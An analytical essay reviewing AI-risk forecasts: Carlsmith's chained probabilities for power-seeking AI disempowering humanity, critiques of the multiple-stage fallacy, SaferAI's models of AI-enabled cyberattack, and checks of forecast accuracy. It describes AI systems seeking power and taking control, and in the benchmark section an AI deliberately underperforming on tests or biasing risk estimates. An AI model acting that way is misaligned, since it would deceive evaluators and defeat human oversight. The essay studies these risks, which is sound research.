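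Some assumptions can't be checked with any such filter. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a forum post with a model derived from the AI Futures one, divides research taste into two parts. One is judging whether a small result will hold up in a large experiment, which AI can practise because the large experiment gives an answer. The other is judging whether a better score means anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If both improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, the model predicts that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. Both rates are guesses, and METR's figure can't settle which is closer to the truth. Tadepalli similarly argues that even if AI takes over AI research in 2027, Anthropic's pace is no evidence of how easily such a system would learn to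 do every other kind of expert work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asks forecasters who changed their minds in November: "Are you this sensitive to the exact set of points on the AECI graph?" He thinks their new forecasts are closer to the truth, but that they should have updated months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own progress. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and recommends plans that would work whether or not it arrives by then. That seems a better use of the evidence than the February median. The report is a good reason to take 2027 seriously, but the exact month comes from combining an uncertain estimate with the few simulations that agreed with it.

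## Carlsmith's estimate of AI catastrophe: multiplying a chain of probabilities

The forecasts so far estimate when AI will be able to do its own research, but mostly leave out whether people would stay in control of it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated a 5% chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. He calculated this by multiplying six probabilities. Some critics have called the result much too low and others much too high, and some blame the multiplication itself.

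### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from having power over people. Such a system might seek power whatever its goals are, because power helps with almost any goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence.

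| Premise (by 2070, assuming the ones above it) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
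| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, destroying most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | 5.1% |

Each figure is a conditional probability, which means that it assumes all the earlier premises are true. With conditional probabilities, multiplying is exact. For any three claims,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

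holds however closely the claims are connected. Any bias must therefore come from the numbers or from the choice of premises.

Small errors in the premises can change the product considerably if they all run in the same direction. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points and the last to 100% gives 12.7%, two and a half times the original estimate. Lowering all six by ten points gives 1.6%. Raising any single premise by ten points brings the product to 6.4% at most. Carlsmith got a range of about 1% to 40% when he used low and high figures for every premise. He also reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

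### Where bias can enter

To estimate a conditional probability, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true and consider what else is probably true of that world. People tend to do too little of this, so they treat the steps as nearly independent.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. Each of five steps towards catastrophe has an 80% chance in a careless world and a 20% chance in a careful one. Someone who doesn't know which world this is would give each step 50% and multiply to get 3%. The correct answer is 16%, because a world that has already taken the first steps is probably a careless one. The probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, rises from 50% to 68%, 76%, 79% and 80%.

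Connections between premises can also make the product too high. The philosopher David Wallace, who reviewed the report, suspected that developers won't be able to build APS systems until they understand AI goals fairly well. If so, the first premise makes the third less likely. And a trillion dollars of damage could frighten governments into acting, which would make the fifth premise less likely.

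Catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. Developers might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or release a dangerous one by accident. Carlsmith therefore calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds, and says he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In a later exchange he doubted that they accounted for anywhere near half of the total risk. If he is right about that and about the six premises, the total risk is below about 10%.

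The number of steps matters too, because few people like giving probabilities close to 0% or 100%. If a cautious person gives every step about 50%, the final probability is 12.5% with three steps and 1.6% with six, whatever the subject. Carlsmith points out that a single direct estimate has the opposite weakness, because it can hide how many separate things have to happen.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

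Eliezer Yudkowsky named this combination of errors in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which implied a 2% chance overall. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably judged the last stages using his existing view of Trump, instead of the view he would hold after Trump had won repeatedly. Trump won the nomination, but one such miss doesn't prove much, since events with a 2% chance should occasionally happen. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, fairly describes the fallacy as a way to "screw up predictive modeling", since the formula is valid and the error is in how people use it.

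Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He worried that the 5% was mostly a product of the format. It lies between the 1.6% that six coin-flips would give and the 12.5% that three would give. Soares's own figures for a three-premise version of the argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he split the same claim into all six premises, he got 69%, eight points lower, even though he was on guard against the fallacy.

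Carlsmith had also tried to guard against this bias. His three-premise version, like the six-premise one, came to about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). This is weak reassurance, because he had already settled on the six-premise answer and tried to keep his numbers consistent with it. He also restated the argument in positive terms, as a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but in that version humanity is still safe if any one of the premises fails. Soares pointed out that giving each premise a 50% chance in that version favours survival just as strongly as before.

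He argued that a real test would make survival depend on several things going right. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions sound as moderate as Carlsmith's, but they multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

In replies printed with the review, Carlsmith found this framing helpful but denied that survival requires all three, since a field that isn't very competent might still solve an easy problem. He also thinks that some claims really do have many parts, such as the claim that someone will win the lottery and then be hit by lightning while a shark is eating them. In his view, splitting that claim into steps is the right way to see that its probability is tiny. If something such as general incompetence would make several steps more likely at once,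 he would make it a separate premise.

Carlsmith is right that avoiding long chains can't be the remedy. But Soares showed that moderate-sounding numbers can support an estimate of either 5% or 77.5%, depending on which outcome is assumed to require every condition to hold. Until someone reconciles the two versions, reasonable-looking probabilities at each step are little evidence that their product is right.

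Newer models face the same problem. In a taxonomy by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, humanity has several layers of protection against AI, and catastrophe happens only if they all fail. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that someone with no evidence either way should estimate a higher risk than they might at first, because of how the layers are related.

### Doubts about the premises

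Other reviewers thought the estimate far too high. The table compares some of their figures with Carlsmith's. Lifland and Kokotajlo are the AI 2027 forecasters, writing here as individual reviewers.

| Reviewer | Possible | Incentives | Alignment hard | Major damage | Loss of power | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
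| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad, a philosopher, wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that any loss of power would be permanent. Garfinkel also doubted instrumental convergence in the form Carlsmith gave it, and thought that developers might find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power. These objections concern what AI systems will be like, so if they are correct, combining the probabilities in a better way won't fix the 5% estimate.

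Thorstad's product is still hard to defend as an overall probability. Anyone who gave even a 1% chance that Carlsmith's 5% was right would have to put the risk at 0.05% or more, 2,500 times Thorstad's figure. Multiplying very small probabilities makes no allowance for the chance that the reasoning behind them is mistaken. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall because he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy.

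A more general objection is that nobody can estimate these probabilities well. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reviews the past events that forecasters have used for comparison, including animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. It finds that none of them helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This objection applies equally to the 0.00002% and 65% estimates. Carlsmith had related doubts. He suspected that detailed visions of the future like his are generally wrong, and noted that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

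In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use ways other than probability to express uncertainty. An estimate of 5% alone doesn't show whether the person giving it has good evidence for that figure or almost no idea.

### Average risk and typical risk

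In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, tried to show what single-number estimates leave out. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, but they assumed that someone would invent advanced AI, set no deadline, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause by deliberately giving an AI destructive orders.

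Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions and multiplied the six answers. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has seen no aliens. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The headline figure was 1.6%, whereas multiplying the average answers to the questions had given 18.7%.

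Most simulations give a low result because the answers are multiplied, so a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% multiply to 13%. A fifth answer of 10% cuts that to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves it unchanged.

Taking account of uncertainty in each step lowers the typical (median) result, but it doesn't by itself lower the average. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 100%, independently of the others. The average for each step is 60%, and six of those multiply to 4.7%. The median result is only 0.8%, but one time in 64 every step is certain and the risk is 100%. Averaged over all the cases, the risk is still 4.7%, but it is concentrated in a few bad cases.

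Bates's 1.6% is therefore lower mainly because of the type of average. It is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability into odds, averages their logarithms and converts the result back. Bates also worked out other averages in discussions with readers:

| How the answers are combined | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from different people mixed at random | 9.7% | 1.6% |
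| Each person's own answers multiplied together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Moving from the ordinary average to the geometric one cuts the risk by a factor of six or more. The geometric mean has respectable defenders as a way to combine several experts' opinions about one question, but it is the wrong way to average over possible worlds. If the world is equally likely to be one with a 1% risk or one with a 49% risk, the chance of catastrophe is 25%, and an insurer who charged for the geometric figure of 9% would expect to lose money. Bates described the simulations as possible worlds, so 9.7% is the better estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The 18.7% is a poor benchmark in any case, because it is the product of geometric means for the separate questions, and answers close to 100% had pulled those means upwards.

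The difference between the rows comes from combining different people's answers. A person who thinks alignment is hard may also think that a misbehaving AI would be hard to stop. Drawing the two answers from different people removes that correlation, and in this survey it nearly halved the ordinary average. Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" but argued that the effect was tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. That argument is reasonable for the claim that most simulations produce low estimates, but much less so for a headline figure.

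A few respondents also had a large influence on the result. When a reader suggested leaving out extreme answers, Bates removed the lowest tenth of answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

The survey also offers a rare check on the multiple-stage fallacy, because it asked respondents for the overall risk directly. Bates thought the average of these direct answers, 23.2%, agreed well with the 18.7%. But the 23.2% is a geometric mean of odds, and the same kind of average over each respondent's own product is 2.3%. The typical respondent's steps therefore implied a risk about a tenth as large as the one they stated directly. Some answers were missing, a few very low ones exaggerate the gap, and the survey doesn't show which estimate is more accurate. Still, the gap suggests that splitting the question can change people's answers a great deal, in the direction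 Yudkowsky and Soares predicted.

Bates cared more about the distribution than about any average, which is right for some decisions. If a bad electrician wired a house, the chance of a fire each year might be 50%, and otherwise 1%. An average of the two is enough to price insurance today, but an owner who doesn't know who did the wiring would do better to find out. Similarly, a funder might pay for research into whether alignment is easy before deciding how much else to spend.

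We can't tell from the survey how much such research would reveal. One respondent might answer 50% because they think the outcome will depend on luck, and another because they don't know whether the problem is easy or nearly impossible. Research would reduce only the second kind of uncertainty, but both respondents would have given Bates the same number.

### Finding the disagreement

A chain of probabilities is more useful for comparing two people than for settling on a number. In the three-premise version, Carlsmith's estimate is about 5% and Soares's is 77%. Replacing one of Soares's figures at a time with Carlsmith's shows where they differ most:

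| Figure Soares takes from Carlsmith | Soares's overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| APS systems are possible by 2070 (65%) | 59% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build (35%) | 28% |
| Misaligned systems in use cause catastrophe (20%) | 16% |

The disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares depends most on whether people could recover after putting dangerous systems into use, and least on when AI arrives, although forecasters spend a great deal of effort on timing. Soares expected the world to waste any warning, as he thought it had after the coronavirus pandemic, when governments still didn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

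Bates's survey points to the same part of the argument. Self-described experts and respondents as a whole gave similar answers to most questions, but the experts put the chance that a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity at 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents.

This use of the chain depends on people publishing their figures for each step. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but Bates could find no new figures for the premises behind it. Doubling the probability of the fifth premise to 80% would be enough to bring the estimate above 10%. Carlsmith had told Soares that he was thinking of raising that probability, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage might well be able to go further. Treating the first two premises as certain would instead bring the estimate to 9.9%.

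Many forecasters now expect AI to automate its own research by the early 2030s, so 65% for APS systems by 2070 looks too low. If Carlsmith's increase came from raising the first premise, his 10% already reflects part of this shift in timelines. If it came from raising the fifth, his estimate should now be higher still. Shorter timelines should also change other premises, because they leave less time to make the systems safe.

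## Models of AI-enabled cyberattack: independent steps and fixed defences

Carlsmith had no past cases to draw on, because no AI system has taken power from humanity. Cyberattacks happen every day, so a forecaster can start from how often they succeed now and estimate how AI would change that. In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published one of the first detailed attempts. Its models multiply probabilities, as Carlsmith's did, and also quantities such as the number of attackers. They keep defences fixed while the attackers' AI improves.

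### From benchmark scores to yearly damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe SaferAI's method. The modellers first choose scenarios, each a combination of a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. For each scenario, the expected damage in a year is the product of four factors:

damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

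If 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, the damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by 20%, the damage roughly doubles.

The modellers estimate a baseline for each factor from past incidents and published statistics, assuming that AI gives attackers no real help. They then match each factor with a benchmark and ask experts what the factor's value would be if attackers had full use of an AI system and a certain benchmark task were the hardest it could do. The modellers use the answers to convert benchmark scores into risk uplift, the increase in the chance or scale of harm that access to an AI system gives an attacker. Experts estimate the chance of success separately for each step of the attack.

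Each expert gives a best guess and a range for each factor. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of yearly damage. Each run uses only one expert's values, so the method avoids mixing different people's answers, which lowered the average in Bates's survey.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Their two benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition exercises, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Of the 43 experts they approached, nine agreed to take part, and these nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks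 on small and medium-sized firms. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, a total of 50 estimates, in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, they used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts.

With the AI of October 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for phishing. It was significantly higher still with an AI able to do every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios. The team had left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make almost no difference, so the seven-out-of-nine result is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

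In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, expected damage fell. Murray and colleagues say this is because the simulated experts thought current AI tools would sometimes hinder the attackers, and because they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Such ranges can lower an average even when the best guess goes up. For quantities, the average is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6. A baseline best guess of 10 attackers, with a range from 2 to 100, gives an average of about 24. If a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the number to 12 and gives a range from 5 to 20, the average drops to about 12. Some of the apparent fall in damage therefore comes from how the simulated experts express uncertainty.

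### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, all five succeed 3.1% of the time. If they all depend on one shared ability, which an attacker either has or lacks, all five succeed 50% of the time. Most real attacks probably fall between these two figures, as in the earlier example of a careless or careful world, where all five steps happened 16% of the time.

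Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at the others.

SaferAI's models partly deal with this. Experts estimate each step's chance of success for a given level of AI ability, assuming that the previous step has succeeded. Murray and colleagues argue that assuming success at the previous step is enough, because an attack ends if any step fails. That is right only if experts understand the assumption to mean that every step so far has succeeded. An expert who considers only the previous step has less information, and in the two-worlds example would arrive at 11% instead of 16%.

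The models leave out the links between the four main factors. For example, more people will probably attempt an attack if it succeeds more often, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the models don't capture this. Suppose AI is equally likely to double all four factors or to leave them all unchanged. Damage then either rises 16-fold or stays the same, which averages 8.5 times the baseline. Treating the factors as independent means multiplying four averages of 1.5, which gives only about 5.1 times the baseline.

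Both of these omissions make the estimate too low, but assuming independence can also make it too high. This can happen when an attacker has two routes and needs only one to work. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time. If both depend on the same ability, the chance stays at 50%. SaferAI's models consist mainly of steps that must all succeed, so assuming independence probably makes their estimates too low overall.

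Modelling the links between factors takes many more estimates, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of factors. Five factors form ten pairs, and ten factors form 45. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, an expert would have to add 225 estimates of how pairs move together to the original 50. There is little data to base them on, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in the added estimates can defeat the purpose of adding them.

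### Defences that stay the same

SaferAI's models describe in detail how AI helps attackers, but not how defenders respond. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That is a reasonable simplification for current AI over a single year, the period the models cover. It is much less reasonable for the results about an AI that can do everything in the benchmarks, because by then defenders would have had time to start using similar AI. Those results probably overestimate the damage.

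Phishing shows how much the assumption of fixed defences can matter. An earlier paper, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment in which an automated system tailored phishing emails to each target. The emails had a click-through rate of 54%, about the same as emails by human experts and far above the 12% for traditional phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If everyone had a filter that good, fewer than 2% of the AI-written emails would both arrive and get a click. Few organisations have such a filter, and attackers would look for ways around it, but a model that includes only the 54% click-through rate will overstate the damage.

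The attackers in SaferAI's models don't adapt either. They follow one sequence of steps, and the attack ends if any step fails, whereas a real attacker might try something else. Criminals also change their methods from year to year. One ransomware group used to lock its victims' data as well as steal it, but now increasingly just steals it. Leaving out this flexibility tends to make the estimate too low. The net effect of keeping both sides fixed depends on which would adapt faster, and the models can't show that.

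### Scenarios that nobody modelled

Murray and colleagues start from lists that give 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and attack, and the cyber application covers nine scenarios. Many of the rest are implausible, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, but others cause real damage. Attacks that AI makes possible for the first time are also mostly missing, because there is no past data for a baseline.

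Leaving scenarios out does no harm if readers consider each scenario separately. Treating the sum of the nine as the total damage assumes that all other attacks cause no damage. The sum is better read as a lower bound, since adding a scenario can only raise it. It may not be a lower bound if the nine estimates are too high, and assuming fixed defences could make them too high.

Several smaller simplifications also affect the estimates:

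| Simplification | Likely effect on estimated damage |
|---|---|
| Attackers always get past an AI system's safeguards | Too high |
| Every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI | Too high |
| Attacks succeed only by routes included in the model | Too low |
| No separate estimate of rare, enormous losses | Too low |
| Each step succeeds or fails completely | Unclear |

SaferAI doesn't estimate the size of these errors, so there is no way to tell whether they cancel out.

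### Benchmarks and simulated experts

Neither benchmark tests how well an AI system can deceive people, although several of the scenarios depend on that. For those steps, experts had to infer an AI's persuasive ability from its skill at technical exercises. It is unclear whether the resulting error overstates or understates what an AI can do. A competition exercise is tidier than a company's network, so a good score may overstate an AI's ability in a real attack. But determined attackers may get more out of an AI than its testers did by combining it with their own tools.

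If an AI system deliberately did badly on the tests, every estimate based on them would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would matter more than any other parameter. Adding scenarios wouldn't help, because they would all depend on the same misleading scores.

The main argument for using simulated experts is that human experts are scarce. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes replacing expert panels with language models, and argues that the models are cheap and fast enough to produce risk estimates for far more systems. SaferAI compared the two on the ransomware scenario that its human experts had covered. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Three of the four main factors are quantities, and if each is 55% too low, the estimated damage is too low by a factor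 of 11. The two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk did differ by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

The simulated experts therefore gave lower estimates than people, but they weren't necessarily further from the truth. One human expert, apparently ignoring the baseline, gave a value with AI that was only a third of it, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task. The simulated experts, for their part, sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI, even though they were told it could do everything the weaker one could.

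Another problem, which Jackson and colleagues point out, is that these estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks they are meant to measure. A language model that underestimates what AI can do will carry that error into every scenario, and more capable models might have reasons to bias their answers. Using five invented experts does not protect against these biases if the same model plays them all.

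### What a Bayesian network adds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to build defences and the dependence between steps into the model. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to those it influences. Each variable has a table of probabilities, with one row for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. In their phishing example, the chance that an employee opens a malicious email depends on both how well AI writes and how good the email filter is. A modeller can then improve the filter in the model and see how much the risk falls. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but for fairly simple chains of steps without a separate part for defences.

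A network can also represent a shared cause directly. If an attacker's skill affects ten steps, the modeller can draw ten arrows from skill to the steps instead of estimating 45 links between pairs. This works only when the modeller knows what the shared cause is. The tables also grow quickly as a variable gains causes. If each cause can take four values, a variable with two causes needs a table of 16 rows, and one with five causes needs 1,024.

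The arrows in a standard network can't form a loop, so it can't represent feedback. For example, better filters lead attackers to change their emails, which leads defenders to change their filters again. A modeller can get around this by copying the network for each month and letting one month's defences depend on the previous month's attacks, but this requires many more numbers. Jackson and colleagues haven't filled in a complete network even without feedback. Their phishing network is an illustration, and they found no standard way to turn test results into the probabilities it needs. The network therefore can't yet show whether SaferAI's estimates are too high or too low.

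### The case for keeping the model coarse

Many of the workshop's participants doubted that the available data justify more complicated models. An expert may have a good idea of how often a certain kind of attacker breaks into a certain kind of company, even if the expert doesn't know every route the attacker could take. A modeller who breaks the question into steps has to choose particular routes and will miss others. Murray and colleagues add that experts who answer narrow questions may each picture a different attack, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen.

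Detail can also make a forecast look too precise if the modeller ignores correlations between errors. Suppose a model multiplies ten factors, each typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about nine. If they all run in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of about 1,000. Puy and colleagues found that adding detail tends to widen a model's range, but the range can still be far too narrow if the added parts are correlated. Estimating the total directly avoids having to specify these correlations, though it relies on experts to allow for them.

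*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives a coarser estimate for biological risk. It collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several specified abilities. These figures show how much the experts thought those abilities would raise the risk, but not which part of an attack AI would make easier. Someone choosing between safeguards needs to know that.

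### Ranking safeguards and setting limits

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers but think the models can help set priorities. This is sensible because an error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor doesn't change how the options rank. Suppose a model puts the yearly damage from releasing an AI system at $600 million, or $300 million with safeguard A and $400 million with safeguard B. If missing scenarios make all three figures a third of the true damage, A is still the better choice.

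Suppose a regulator uses the same model to enforce a damage limit of $1 billion a year. The system passes without any safeguard, although the true damage would be $1.8 billion, or $1.2 billion with safeguard B. The regulator approves a system it meant to forbid because of the same error that did not affect the ranking.

Some errors can also change how a model ranks options. A company whose existing safeguard stops half of all attacks might be choosing between a second one that stops 50% and another that stops 40%. If all the safeguards work independently, 25% of attacks get through with the first choice and 30% with the second. But if the 50% safeguard stops exactly the attacks that the existing one already stops, half of attacks still get through. The 40% safeguard is then better, as long as it is independent of the existing one. A ranking is reliable only if the model's errors affect all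 the options about equally.

Legal thresholds can also concern the size of a single event, whereas SaferAI estimates expected yearly damage. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers risks that could contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Expected yearly damage of $100 million could mean a steady stream of small frauds or a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion disaster. The law covers the second case, and SaferAI's models are weakest on such rare, enormous losses.

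A regulator could instead require that the chance of exceeding $1 billion stay below, say, 5%. That addresses the right quantity, but the result then depends heavily on the width of the model's range, which can be too narrow if the model assumes independence. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing thresholds may call for cautious assumptions and upper bounds, while lower bounds may be enough for setting priorities. However, a cautious model may lead the regulator to block systems that would have been safe.

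SaferAI's companion paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), reviews five established safety-critical industries and recommends combining probability estimates with deterministic rules. A regulator could, for example, require certain safeguards for every system above a given level of ability. The requirement would apply even if the risk model's damage estimate were three times too low.

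## Checking models before the outcome is known

A regulator who uses a risk model to set limits wants to know in advance whether the model's estimates are three times too low. In most fields, people can check this by comparing earlier estimates with what happened. Jackson and colleagues give the example of insurers, who can check a model of flood risk against flood records. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no such records for AI, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models.

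Capability forecasts can eventually be checked, but often only after what they describe has stopped mattering. In 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. People were still forecasting how fast scores would rise in 2022, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% the next year. Sarma and colleagues report that the leading models' scores have since become so close that the test barely separates them. Forecasters can now check their MMLU predictions, but they learn little about today's systems by doing so.

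### Forecasts that have come due

The AI 2027 scenario contained many numbers that its authors could later check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of progress in 2025 with what the scenario had predicted. Overall, progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted, and most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. As more data came in, they raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

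A milestone that the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would arrive in December 2027 at 65% of the predicted pace, in August 2027 at 75%, and in March 2027 at 90%. These dates assume that the fraction stays constant. The authors expected later dates because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

The grade also depends on the grading method. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. The average over individual predictions is 75%, and their median is 84%. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the mistaken curve on the graph the authors had shared. Readers who had seen only the graph could fairly call the forecast too fast. Labour speed-up was behind schedule mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping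 in early 2025.

A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, allows a comparison with people who hadn't written a scenario. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the answers of the survey's 421 respondents. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not a neutral sample.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
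|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

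The respondents predicted most of the benchmark scores well but greatly underestimated revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure that was months out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the old figure explains less than half of the error. AI 2027 came closer on revenue, predicting $18 billion for OpenAI alone when the outcome was about $20 billion. Like the survey respondents, it overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified. It predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, and the best score was 74.5%.

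A forecast can also look wrong long before it comes due. In January, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours. In November, the best model's time horizon on METR's new suite was about a working week, near the top of her January range and well below her March guess. The suites differ too much to judge the forecasts fairly, but her January forecast may turn out to be better than her March one.

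In a similar case, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that all three groups on its panel (experts, superforecasters and members of the public) expected an 80% horizon of between three and four hours by the end of 2026. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

### What near-term accuracy says about the long term

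The institute's largest test began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had reached their deadlines, and the institute scored the answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers four questions about AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and specialists 24.6%. AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Both groups also greatly overestimated how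 much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

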